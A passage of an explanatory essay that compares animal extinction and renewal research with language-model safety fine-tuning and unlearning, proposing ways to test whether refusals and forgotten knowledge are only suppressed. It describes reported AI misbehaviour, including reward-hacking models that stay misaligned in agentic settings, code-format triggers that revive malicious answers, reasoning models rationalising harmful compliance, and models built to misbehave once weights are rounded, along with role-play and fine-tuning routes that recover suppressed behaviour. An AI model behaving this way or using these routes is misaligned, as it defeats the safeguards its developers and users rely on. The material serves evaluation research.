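The problem is the context's strength of −0.45. A context with negative strength is a safety signal, which standard tests can detect. The animal should be less afraid of another feared cue there than elsewhere, and it should be slow to start fearing the context itself when the experimenter pairs it with shock. Bouton and Dale King ran tests of this kind in 1983 and found renewal without evidence that the extinction context had become a safety signal. Extinction contexts in later studies have often failed such tests too.

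Bouton proposes instead that context only selects between the cue's two meanings. On this account, the extinction chamber has no effect on other feared cues because it does not itself signal safety. The question is still open for learning in which an animal has to act for its reward, as Peschken and colleagues' pigeons did. They point to evidence that the context can directly inhibit the particular response in such cases.

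The first account is closely related to how language models are trained. In a network with one layer of weights and a squared-error loss, ordinary gradient training is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If every training example contains both a request and a chat format, the correction is shared between them, because nothing in the loss favours changing only the weights for the request. A large language model has many layers and could just as well learn a selective rule, such as declining the request only in that format. Either way, some of the old behaviour should return when the format changes.

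The two accounts differ on behaviour that the fine-tuning did not target. A tester could request another unwanted behaviour inside and outside the fine-tuning context. If the model refuses it more often inside, the context has come to favour refusal. If the refusal rate changes only for the target behaviour, the context is probably selecting. This experiment is a proposal adapted from the animal tests.

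### What counts as context for a model

A model's context includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the language and format of the question, and the setting, such as a chat or a task the model carries out as an agent by calling software tools. A tester can also change the context by asking an indirect question, which needs the target fact as a step towards another answer, though this is close to being a new cue.

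The pigeon results are a reason not to choose test contexts by how important they look to a person. A template that wraps every training example could matter more than the subject of the conversation. The tester should therefore list the system prompts, settings, languages and formats that the fine-tuning data covers, then test outside that list. It is worth trying more than one new context, since extinction in several contexts reduces renewal in animals, and training on varied formats might do the same for a model.

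At least one test should use the context in which the model learned the target, because renewal is usually strongest when testing returns to that context (ABA renewal). This is easy for a planted target, because the tester has the original training examples. Knowledge from pretraining mostly came from running text without user or assistant turns, so the closest match is to give the model a document to continue.

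The tester also has to run the original model, from before safety fine-tuning, in each of the same contexts. That model may have learned a fact and still fail to produce it in Hindi or as part of a longer deduction, so its score in each context is needed to calculate the recovery fraction. A comparison model, where one exists, shows how often guessing or hints in the prompt lead to the right answer. This check matters more as the number of contexts grows, because a tester who tries fifty will probably find one with a high score by luck. The score can be based on the number of correct answers or on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

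### From chat to tools

Much refusal training consists of conversations, but companies increasingly use models as agents. The test is whether a model that learned to refuse a request in chat also refuses to carry it out with tools.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request, harmful or harmless, appeared in three versions, one as plain chat, one with tools available, and one with both tools and added pressure. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as skipping a required approval. One column of the table gives the share of harmful requests that each of five models refused in chat. The other columns give the share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools but no added pressure.

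| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all system prompts | Unsafe call, neutral system prompt | Unsafe call, safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

The checks flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with harmless requests, so false alarms can't account for most of these figures. Command R's low figure seems to reflect a tendency not to call tools, rather than refusals that carried over to tool use. It called a tool on only 11% of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

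The last column has a rough parallel in extinction research. Carpenter and colleagues report that presenting a neutral stimulus from the extinction sessions again later can reduce the return of fear by reminding the subject of what happened in those sessions. A safety reminder in the system prompt may work in a similar way, but it is also an instruction, so it could help even a model that had no refusal training.

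The requests were matched in intent but not word for word. The versions with tools named the tools, so the wording changed along with the context. Testing a second wording of each request in chat would show how many refusals disappear through rewording alone. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) comes closer to changing only the context. It kept the model and the requests fixed and added a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools and the tools' specifications. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 58% to 3%.

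Distraction may explain some of this drop in refusals. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that handle images as well as text also refused less often when they used tools, on three safety benchmarks. Showing the model the original request and image again just before its final response restored part of the lost refusals. The harmful request had evidently become less prominent as tool output accumulated. In an animal experiment, this would be like making the tone fainter while also changing the context, which would make the result weak evidence about renewal.

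None of these studies has a comparison model, because refusal training has no natural one. That matters less than usual here, since a model that had lost its tendency to comply with harmful requests would not start complying just because someone gave it a list of tools. The results are good evidence of suppression for these models and this change of context.

### Returning to the context where the misbehaviour began

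In those studies, nobody knows exactly where the models learned to comply. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025) is nearer to a full ABA design. A model learned to cheat on agentic programming tasks during reinforcement learning (context A), and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. Safety training on chat-style prompts (context B) then made it look well behaved in chat, but misalignment remained when it was tested on agentic tasks (context A).

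In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pattern on a small scale with controls. They started from an earlier finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also begins to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in this way, then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of harmless, helpful chat. The malicious answers to ordinary questions almost stopped. When the system prompt asked for answers in a format resembling code, the rate was 0.41%, ten times the rate without that prompt. The control, a GPT-4o never trained on the insecure code, gave no malicious answers under the same system prompt.

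This is a small renewal effect. With eight questions, a hundred answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400. The chat training therefore carried over almost completely to the coding format, and a developer might reasonably be more impressed by that than by the few exceptions.

The effect was far larger when the chat examples and the insecure code were mixed in one training set. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers 22.3% of the time with the coding format and less than 0.4% of the time without it. This shows how readily a model learns to treat a format as a context when the format separates two kinds of training example, but it isn't extinction, because training presented the good and bad examples together.

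A question's subject can bring out learned behaviour, just as its format can. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When such recipes made up a fifth of the training set, the model answered general questions properly but gave some malicious answers to versions of the same questions with a fishing or maritime theme, at a rate of 8.7% for one version. Looking at the training data would lead a tester to try fish-related questions, which a standard list of contexts would be unlikely to include.

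### Indirect questions

Unlearning usually trains on direct questions or plain statements about the target. A model trained this way may fail to give an actor's nationality but still correctly name the continent his country is on. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such cases, with six kinds of indirect question drawn from general knowledge and the Harry Potter books. The paper uses it to test six unlearning methods on three models.

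The forget quality score is the percentage of the original model's accuracy that is lost after unlearning. If accuracy on one type of question fell from 80% to 20%, forget quality would be 75. Computing the score separately for each type accounts for how difficult the original model found that type.

The scores varied widely with the structure of the question. One method, task vectors, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the material to forget and then subtracts the resulting change in the weights. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, it scored 59.0 on direct questions and 63.5 on chained ones, like the one about the continent, but only 27.6 on questions that require reasoning backwards from a consequence that did not occur. Testing only direct and chained questions would have suggested that the method removed about 60% of the model's accuracy, although it removed little more than a quarter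 on the backward-reasoning questions.

The question structure that leaked the most varied. Gradient ascent on Qwen3-14B scored 84.0 on backward questions but only 7.4 on questions where the model has to eliminate the alternatives. On Llama, PALU, a method that works on a few selected tokens, scored 14.6 on backward questions and 78.6 on elimination questions. What counts as outside the training context therefore seems to depend on the method as well as the data.

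It is harder to tell how much of this is stored knowledge coming back. There are few continents, and a model that has lost a person's nationality may still guess the continent from the name. Some questions may also reveal too much about the answer. One published example of the backward type states a rule and says that someone doesn't fit its consequence, so a model could work out the answer by logic without knowing anything about the books. In several cases the score was negative, as low as −54.8, which means that the model did better on those questions after unlearning than before, though unlearning seems unlikely to have added knowledge. A model trained without the facts would show how well a model can do by guessing and logic alone, but Qian and colleagues don't include one.

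Rewording a direct question is a much milder change and seems to have little effect. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a study of unlearning in several languages, the gap between the core questions and reworded versions ranged from −3.7 to +1.6 percentage points on the forgotten material.

### English prompts and other languages

Students at the University of Massachusetts and researchers at Microsoft reported what look like the highest and lowest recovery figures for changed contexts (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, 2026). They taught a Llama model with 3 billion weights the facts about TOFU's invented authors, then used four fine-tuning methods, including RMU and negative preference optimization, to make it forget two of those authors (40 questions). Microsoft Research described the work for a general audience in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* at the end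 of November 2026.

Three of the four unlearning methods scored above 0.9 out of 1 on the usual measure, similarity to a model that had never seen the two authors. A second language model then wrote eight kinds of prompts to recover the facts, including role-play, claims of authority and multiple choice, and revised the ones that failed. A third model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. On average, the prompts succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% for the model with no unlearning.

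This result doesn't quite show that nearly everything returned through renewal, because the design leaves out the treated models' score on plain questions under the same judge. Of the eight kinds of prompt, the one closest to a plain question succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, while multiple choice did worst, at 45% to 70%. Much of the "recovered" knowledge may therefore have been available without any change of context, and the standard measure may have missed it.

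The judge may also be unreliable. A person who checked ten responses agreed with it on seven. Two of the other three were plausible but wrong answers that the judge had counted as recoveries, including one that gave an author's parents the wrong professions. A model that had never read about these authors could produce similar answers. TOFU makes such a model easy to train, but Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues didn't test one on the same prompts. The closeness to 87.5% suggests that a lot survived unlearning, but we can't tell how much from it.

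They also translated the 40 questions into seven other languages, and only 33 of the 1,116 responses (2.95%) counted as leaks. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none.

This is the opposite of what a simple renewal account predicts. The facts and the unlearning were both in English, so a question in Arabic is an AAB test. If unlearning were tied to English as extinction is tied to the chamber where it took place, the facts should have been easier to recover in Arabic than in English.

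One possible explanation is that the model could never give these facts in Arabic. It learned them from a small set of English examples, and the untreated model's 87.5% applies only to the English prompts. Without the untreated model's score in the other languages, the 2.95% can't be converted into a recovery fraction. If the untreated model also scored about 3%, there was nothing to recover. Similarly, an animal can't show renewal to a cue it never responded to, and for facts learned in English, a question in Arabic may be more like a new cue than an old cue in a new context.

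Another possibility is that the forgetting spread. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that forgetting trained in one language carries over substantially to others. If the languages share an internal representation of the fact and unlearning disrupts it, changing the language changes the context only superficially. This would be evidence that forgetting does not depend strongly on context, at least for language.

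The scoring may also have lowered the figure. In the multilingual test, a response counted as a leak if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer, and no one had checked the threshold against human judgement. A correct answer in different words or another script could easily fall below it. All four methods leaked at the same rate in six of the seven languages, although they differed by more than eleven points in English. This would be expected if responses to the same few questions passed the threshold under every method, perhaps because the answers are mostly names.

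The English test also applied more pressure, using adversarial prompts that went through several revisions, while the translated questions were plain. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues caution against treating the two percentages as equivalent.

An inexpensive experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would teach a model the facts in several languages, confirm that it can give them in each, and then apply unlearning in English only. The treated model, the untreated model and a model that never learned the facts would all answer the same plain questions in every language, and speakers of each language would grade the answers. If renewal occurs, the treated model should lose less in the other languages than in English, compared with the untreated model. Equal losses in every language would mean that the forgetting had spread beyond English.

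## Testing after delay, unrelated training or disturbance

A tester can also change a treated model's weights in ways that carry no information about the target behaviour. If the behaviour then returns, the change can't have taught it. The closest finding in animals is spontaneous recovery, in which an extinguished response returns after a delay.

### How much returns, and when

After extinction and a rest, Pavlov's dogs salivated at the cue again. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) therefore described extinction as a temporary change that makes the cue inhibit the response.

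Quirk (2002), in *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, traced the recovery over two weeks. Rats heard a tone paired with a shock seven times and, an hour later, the tone alone 20 times. Separate groups then heard the tone again after 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 or 14 days. Freezing rose gradually with the delay and reached 100% recovery by day 10. Rats that had no extinction did not become more afraid over the same period, so a general growth of fear over time does not explain the rise. Rats whose fear had fully returned lost it faster in a second round of extinction, so at least some of the extinction learning had survived.

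Quirk's rats had extinction an hour after learning, and their fear returned completely. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier report that fear hardly returns when extinction takes place within an hour of learning.

Recovery doesn't always increase with the delay after extinction. In *Temporal dynamics of recovery from extinction shortly after extinction acquisition*, rats tested one or four hours after extinction froze more than rats tested after eight or 24 hours. In human volunteers, *The impact of distal stress on the spontaneous recovery* reports no more recovery two weeks after extinction than one day after. Recovery depended more on the measure than on the delay. The volunteers' expectation of a shock returned strongly, their fear ratings and startle responses returned weakly, and their skin conductance showed no recovery. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear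 conditioning*, which covers 242 articles, finds that most experimenters wait about 24 hours and that this delay might produce the strongest effects. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to pool their results.

Robert Rescorla, who helped devise the 1972 rule, tested in 2004 whether the gap between training and extinction also matters. In his first experiment, 16 rats spent eight days learning that one cue, a noise or a light, brought food, then eight days learning that the other did. The next day, he extinguished both cues together. When he tested the rats two and seven days later, they went to the food tray more often for the cue they had learned more recently. The two cues had extinguished at the same rate, so a difference in their original strength is unlikely to explain the result. He found the same pattern in rats that pressed levers and pulled chains, and in pigeons.

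### Why a delay brings a response back

Bouton, as noted earlier, treats a later date as a different context. Lynn Devenport's temporal weighting rule makes a similar idea exact. The animal averages its experiences with a cue, and weights each one by 1 divided by the time since it happened. If learning took place a days before extinction and the test takes place t days after it, the original learning has a share of

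[1/(a + t)] / [1/(a + t) + 1/t] = t / (a + 2t)

In Rescorla's first experiment, training with the recent cue ended one day before extinction, and training with the older cue ended nine days before. Two days after extinction, the rule gives the original learning a share of 2/5 = 0.40 for the recent cue and 2/13 = 0.15 for the older one. Seven days after extinction, the shares are 0.47 and 0.30. The share is larger for the recent cue at both times, which matches the order Rescorla found.

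Paskewitz and colleagues explain spontaneous recovery without using time as a context. They let negative strengths, such as that of the extinction chamber, fade while positive ones last. At every time step, a negative strength w loses a small fraction ρ of its size:

w ← w − ρw, only if w < 0

In the earlier example of extinction in a new chamber, the tone's strength ended at 0.42 and the chamber's at −0.41. With ρ = 0.002, the value in their simulations, the chamber's strength shrinks to about −0.06 after a delay of 1,000 steps. The tone's strength stays at 0.42, so the expected shock rises from 0.01 to 0.36. If both strengths faded at the same rate, they would keep cancelling and the expectation of shock would not return.

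Paskewitz and colleagues cite direct evidence for this kind of fading. In one experiment, rats were as afraid of a threatening cue after 35 days as after one day, but a separate safety cue had lost some of its power to reduce that fear. However, their model can't explain why two cues extinguished in the same chamber at different times recover by different amounts, because the chamber's fading affects both equally. Fading that starts after extinction also can't explain why the gap before extinction matters, as Rescorla found. His results fit the weighting rule better, although in his experiments the older cue also had a longer gap between training and test.

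Neither explanation easily accounts for the complete recovery in Quirk's rats. The weighting rule never gives the original learning more than half the total weight, and in the worked example of fading, the expectation of shock can't rise above 0.42. Freezing could still recover completely if a rat whose expectation is about one half already freezes as much as it can.

Pavlov also found that a novel stimulus, such as an unexpected noise, could briefly restore salivation to an extinguished cue without a waiting period. He called this disinhibition. In his account, the noise makes the dog look and listen, and this reaction disrupts whatever process is under way. The same disturbance should therefore weaken an intact response but strengthen an extinguished one, because it disrupts the inhibition suppressing it.

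### A response that rebounds from zero

The most detailed model of spontaneous recovery comes from research on movement. *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning* (Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr, 2006) describes an experiment in which 14 volunteers moved the handle of a robot arm to a target. The robot pushed the hand sideways in proportion to the hand's speed, and the volunteers learned to push back. The robot then reversed the force for 15 trials, which cancelled the learned push. Finally, the robot held the hand on a straight line, so the volunteers had almost no error to correct, while sensors recorded how hard they pushed sideways.

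The model has two processes that learn from the same error. One learns fast and forgets fast, and the other learns slowly and forgets slowly:

x_f(n+1) = A_f x_f(n) + B_f e(n)

x_s(n+1) = A_s x_s(n) + B_s e(n)

Here n is the trial number, x_f and x_s are the fast and slow states, and their sum, x, is the response. The error e is f − x, where f is the force the volunteer has to cancel. A is the fraction of a state retained from one trial to the next, and B is the fraction of the error added to that state. Smith and colleagues fitted A_f = 0.59 and B_f = 0.21 for the fast process, and A_s = 0.992 and B_s = 0.02 for the slow one.

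The table follows these equations with f = 1 until learning levels off, then f = −1 until the response is practically zero, and then e fixed at 0.

| Stage | Fast state | Slow state | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of learning | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| After 4 trials with the force reversed | −0.51 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| 1 trial with no error | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 8 trials with no error | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
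| 50 trials with no error | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 95 trials with no error | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

After the reversal, the slow state still has four fifths of its value, but the fast state cancels it out, so a tester who measured only the response would think the learning had gone. Once the errors stop, the fast state disappears within a few trials and more than half of the learned response comes back. That response then fades as the slow state decays.

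The volunteers showed the same pattern. Their sideways push started at or below zero, swung back towards what they had first learned over the next 10 to 20 trials, and had mostly faded by trial 90. Neither a single-process model nor a model with separate processes for the two directions of error and equal learning rates predicted this rebound. The volunteers' rebound was smaller than the one in the table, as expected after a longer reversal. If the reversed force lasts 15 trials, as in the experiment, the response in the equations falls to −0.17 and later peaks at only 0.24, because the extra trials reduce the slow state. *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* argues that two processes are too few for learning over months or years.

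In these equations, the size of the rebound also depends on how the response reached zero. If the force stops instead of reversing, which is closer to extinction in the strict sense, the response falls more gradually. By the time it is down to 0.05, the slow state has dropped to about 0.08, so almost nothing is left to rebound. In this model, a large hidden remainder builds up only when something actively pushes the response the other way. Refusal training and gradient ascent both do this, so they may be more likely than passive extinction to leave a remainder, though this is an inference from equations that nobody fitted to a language model.

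### What can stand in for time

A stored network doesn't change with time, so it can't literally show spontaneous recovery. The nearest counterpart to a delay is further training on material unrelated to the target. This mapping is an inference, and it gives up part of the definition, since an animal recovers with no further training. But a rat that waits ten days in its home cage goes on eating, sleeping and learning about other things, so its delay also includes unrelated experience. And the passing of time may not be what matters. Smith and colleagues count decay in trials because earlier studies of short-term movement learning found little loss over periods of up to an hour, but considerable loss when people or animals kept moving without seeing their errors. Further training makes a network's weights drift in a similar way. It is also common in practice, because companies adapt many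 models to their own purposes after safety fine-tuning.

If Bouton is right that a date is a context, a tester could also test the effect of delay without further training, by putting a later date in the system prompt and seeing whether the target behaviour returns. This test belongs with the tests of changed context and would take very little work to add to them.

The nearest counterpart to disinhibition is a small disturbance to the whole network. The tester could add random noise to the weights or round them to fewer digits. Engineers routinely use this rounding, called quantization, to make models smaller and cheaper to run.

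### Running the test

The tester first chooses the unrelated data and fixes all the training settings, including the order of the examples, the learning rate and the number of steps. The tester should also search the data to confirm that it contains nothing about the target. The tester then trains the treated model on this data, saves checkpoints, and measures the target and some general abilities at each one.

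The checkpoints should be close together at the start, because a single test at the end of a long run could miss a recovery that had already faded. In the movement model, the rebound peaks after eight trials and then fades, and rats can show more recovery after one hour than after 24.

Two other models go through exactly the same training. The comparison model shows how much of any gain comes from general improvement or from hints in the data. The original model, from before safety fine-tuning, has the role of Quirk's rats without extinction and shows what the training does to the target when nothing is suppressing it. With invented figures, suppose the three models start with these scores on a multiple-choice test and then take 100 steps of unrelated training:

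| Model | Before | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 61% |
| Treated | 30% | 47% |
| Comparison | 28% | 29% |

The recovery fraction is (47 − 30) / (65 − 30), or 0.49, and the comparison model's one-point gain accounts for almost none of it. The original model got worse while the treated model got better, as Pavlov's account of disinhibition predicts, and this crossing pattern would be hard to explain except by suppression.

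The same three models can be tested with rounding or added noise, varying the size of the disturbance instead of the number of steps. The noise test needs several runs with different random numbers, because a single draw might help or harm a model by luck.

### Harmless fine-tuning and refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests with helpful answers. The share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmfully rose from about 5% to over 30%. For the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, it rose from almost zero to about 16%. Larger learning rates and smaller batches of examples generally led to more harmful answers.

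Nearly every example in a harmless dataset like this one shows a request followed by an answer that complies with it. If the behaviour being tested is the tendency to comply, the data trains that behaviour on different subjects, which is closer to retraining on related material than to a delay. A stricter test of unrelated training would use plain text with no requests in it, such as encyclopedia articles.

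O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning on Wikipedia was a test of that stricter kind, for knowledge instead of refusals. It undid the added safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. This comparison is good evidence that the safeguards only suppressed the knowledge.

For refusals, the more recent evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers often make them by further training an ordinary chat model on mathematics or programming problems. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested a range of openly available reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on 313 plainly harmful requests. The original chat models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models made from them did so 60% to 95% of the time. The reasoning training for one family of models used only 1,000 examples.

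The models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. The chain of thought often labelled a request harmful and then supplied an innocent reason that nothing in the request had suggested, for example that somebody asking how to steal card details from a shop might be testing its security. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, followed such reasoning. Yong and Bach searched one model family's training data for phrases typical of this reasoning, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none of the frequent ones.

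After reasoning training, the models comply with harmful requests but can still classify them as harmful. This rules out the explanation that they comply because they no longer understand what the user is asking for. It is weaker evidence than it seems for the researchers' view that something other than simple forgetting is at work. The models could have learned to recognise harmful requests in pretraining, and that recognition would survive even if the reasoning training had wiped out every effect of the refusal training.

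The 60% to 95% is also hard to interpret as a measure of recovery. The judge, another language model, rated answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), and Yong and Bach set a low threshold of 2 for a harmful answer. Reasoning training also both alters the weights and introduces a new format, the long chain of thought, in which the model may never have practised refusing, so part of the effect could be renewal. Testing the trained model without a chain of thought, and the original chat model with one, would be one way to separate the effects of the weights and the format. If the trained model refused again when answering directly, the format would account for much of the loss of refusals.

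The drop in refusals after mathematics training is easy to counteract, whatever its mechanism. When Yong and Bach mixed as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning into the training of one model with 7 billion weights, the model refused over 95% of the requests on safety tests and kept its reasoning ability. To find out whether earlier refusal training still contributes anything, a developer would have to repeat this with a model that never had any. If that model needed many more than 50 examples to get the same result, some effect of the refusal training must have survived the mathematics training.

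### Forgotten documents that return on schedule

Training on other material can also bring back learning that safety fine-tuning never targeted. In a study reported in 2024, Yanlai Yang and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a series of documents, one at a time, and repeated the series many times in the same order. As usual, a model's loss on a document rose once training moved on to others. But after a few rounds, the loss began to fall again before training returned to that document. Yang and colleagues called this anticipatory recovery and found that it was stronger in larger models.

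No two documents appeared in the same prompt, so the model could not read the answer off its input. But this is a poor match for spontaneous recovery, in which a behaviour returns after time passes. Here the return depends on the repeated order, and the other documents seem to act as cues for what comes next. The forgetting was also a side effect of training on other things, since nobody had tried to make the model unlearn the documents.

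The result does affect the choice of unrelated data. Text that always came shortly before the target in an earlier fine-tuning run might help bring the target back, even if it contains none of the target. A tester who planted the target should avoid reusing the neighbouring examples, or at least shuffle them and compare the original and shuffled orders.

### Rounding the weights

Developers usually store each weight with 16 bits. Rounding to 4 bits leaves each weight only 16 possible values within its group. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested how this rounding affects unlearning. At full precision, models treated with unlearning methods that also protect general abilities kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. After rounding to 4 bits, they kept 83%. If the original model's knowledge counts as 100%, the recovery fraction is (83 − 21) / (100 − 21), or 0.78. Rounding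 to 8 bits had little effect.

This is strong evidence of suppression, because the rounding procedure has no access to the target and can't supply any facts about it.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the size of the weight changes. Unlearning methods that protect general abilities use small learning rates and move each weight only a little. Suppose rounding keeps one decimal place, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the rounded model has the weight it would have had without unlearning. With 8 bits the steps are about 16 times finer, so many more of the changes survive rounding.

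The explanation is incomplete, because rounding doesn't cancel the unlearning on average. Suppose a set of weights is spread evenly between rounding points 0.1 apart, and each weight moves up by 0.02. One in five will cross a boundary and jump by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. Rounding therefore concentrates the unlearning in fewer weights and adds errors everywhere else. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding errors would help to identify the cause. If noise also brought the target back, the unlearning would be fragile in general, as disinhibition would suggest. If only rounding did, the cause would more likely be that the original and treated models round to nearly the same weights.

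In the extreme case, rounding a model's weights cancels the fine-tuning exactly. Also in 2024, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately produce a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once a user rounds its weights. A safety test on the full-precision model then doesn't test the rounded model that people run.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a larger learning rate, applied only to the parts of the model most involved in the target, so that the changes are big enough to survive rounding. In 2025, Yicheng Lang and colleagues found that cruder training algorithms, which make noisier updates to the weights, often produced unlearning that better withstood both rounding and further fine-tuning. Either approach may make a treated model pass the rounding test without removing any more of what it had learned. Similarly, a response in the movement model may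 stay at zero after a small disturbance only because the process hiding it is strong enough to last.

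## Testing after retraining on related material

Retraining on related material can teach a model about the target, unlike rounding its weights, so the tester must make sure the retraining doesn't supply the answers under test. Testers usually retrain the treated model on one part of the target and ask only about another. The closest finding in animals is reinstatement, the return of an extinguished response after the outcome has occurred on its own.

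### Shocks without the tone

Robert Rescorla and Donald Heth described reinstatement in 1975. Their rats learned to fear a cue, went through extinction, and then received shocks without the cue. When the cue next came on, much of the fear had returned. Because the cue was absent during these shocks, they could not have taught the rats that it predicted shock. A rat that had lost the association might have become more nervous in general, but it would have had no reason to fear that cue more than any other.

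The effect depends on where the shocks take place. Paskewitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which shocks in the test chamber brought back more fear than shocks elsewhere, and they explain the difference with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In the earlier example, extinction left the tone at 0.42 and the chamber at −0.41, so the rat expected almost no shock. Two shocks in the chamber without the tone raise the chamber's strength to −0.11 and then to 0.19. The tone's strength is still 0.42, so the rat now expects 0.61 when it hears the tone. Shocks in a different chamber would leave the test chamber at −0.41.

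The same arithmetic shows why the experiment needs a control. A control rat knows the tone and the chamber but has never had a shock, so its fear of both starts at 0. Two shocks raise its fear of the chamber to 0.51. It will also freeze when the tone sounds, because it is afraid of the chamber. The evidence of retention is therefore the fear that the tone adds to the fear of the chamber, which is 0.42 for the first rat and 0 for the control.

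This explanation is incomplete. *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus* (2002) reports that fear also returned when rats received the shocks in the extinction chamber and heard the cue in a different one. The effect was specific to the cue and smaller if the rats had also spent time in the extinction chamber without shocks. If the rule treats the two chambers as separate cues, it doesn't explain why shocks in one would affect fear in the other.

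Reinstatement also occurs in people. In the first experiment of *Are fear memories erasable?*, 18 volunteers went through extinction until their skin conductance no longer differed between the threatening cues and a safe one. Fear of the extinguished cues returned at the reinstatement test, and reminding the volunteers of a cue before extinction did not prevent this. But shocks can also cause general alarm. In *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, unsignalled shocks raised avoidance, expectation of shock and skin conductance only for the cue that had always been safe. This increase does not show whether a memory survived, and an experimenter who measured only responses to the threatening cue would have missed it.

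### Forgotten items that return without practice

The nearest counterpart in a network is to retrain it on some forgotten items and test it on others. This comparison is an inference, and the match is loose because every retrained item includes both a cue and its outcome. In both procedures, however, the pairing under test never appears.

Researchers noticed the effect in small networks long before language models. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut taught a network a set of arbitrary associations, disrupted them by teaching it new ones, and then retrained it on only some of the originals. Its performance on the other originals improved too. Paul Atkins and Jaap Murre pointed out in 1998 that such an improvement can come from recovery of what the network had learned before, or from generalization, which would also help a network that had never seen the items. James Stone called the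 effect free-lunch learning and reported it in people too. In 2007, he and Peter Jupp proved for simple networks that it follows from storing many associations in the same weights.

For example, suppose a network has three weights. The output for item A is the sum of weights 1 and 2, and the output for item B is the sum of weights 2 and 3. Both outputs are correct after learning. If every weight then falls by 1, both outputs are 2 too low. Retraining on A alone raises weights 1 and 2 by 1 each, which corrects A. B is now only 1 too low, because it shares weight 2 with A.

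With other damage, retraining on A can make B worse. If only weight 1 falls by 1, B is still correct, but retraining on A then adds 0.5 to each of A's two weights and makes B 0.5 too high. If the damage to each weight is instead random and independent, with the same variance, retraining on A lowers B's expected squared error by a quarter.

A network that never learned the items gets no such benefit. Suppose its weights all start at 0 and the correct output for A is 2. Training on A raises weights 1 and 2 by 1 each, which also raises the output for B to 1. This helps if the correct output for B is above 0.5 and hurts if it is below 0.5. If the correct outputs for A and B are unrelated, B doesn't improve on average.

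Unlike random damage, unlearning makes all the correct answers about the target material less likely together. It may do this through a shared block, meaning something that affects all those answers, such as a tendency to answer badly whenever the topic comes up. Retraining on a few items would then weaken that tendency, and the other answers would return too.

### Splitting the target

To run the test, the developer divides the target into facts that don't help to predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and randomly sorts them into two sets. The unlearning has to cover both sets. The tester then retrains the treated model on one set and tests it on the held-out set. The original model and the comparison model get the same retraining. If the comparison model improves on the held-out questions, either the facts were not independent or the retraining taught something else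 that helps, such as the question format.

Deeb and Roger introduced this design for language models in 2024. They tested mainly an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on four sets of facts:

- the years of major events of the twentieth century
- questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, grouped into subjects with little in common
- questions from WMDP, after removing those that overlapped
- invented people with random years of birth, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning

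Only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity passed the filter for independent facts. In each run, Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 of these questions and held out the other 157. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

On the three sets that the model had learned in pretraining, the same retraining brought the treated models back to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy, whether they had been treated with RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on material to keep, or training on wrong answers. With RMU on the historical years, most of the lost accuracy came back even after unlearning so strong that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%. Deeb and Roger chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the held-out questions, which may have raised the figures by a few points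 but could hardly explain so large a recovery.

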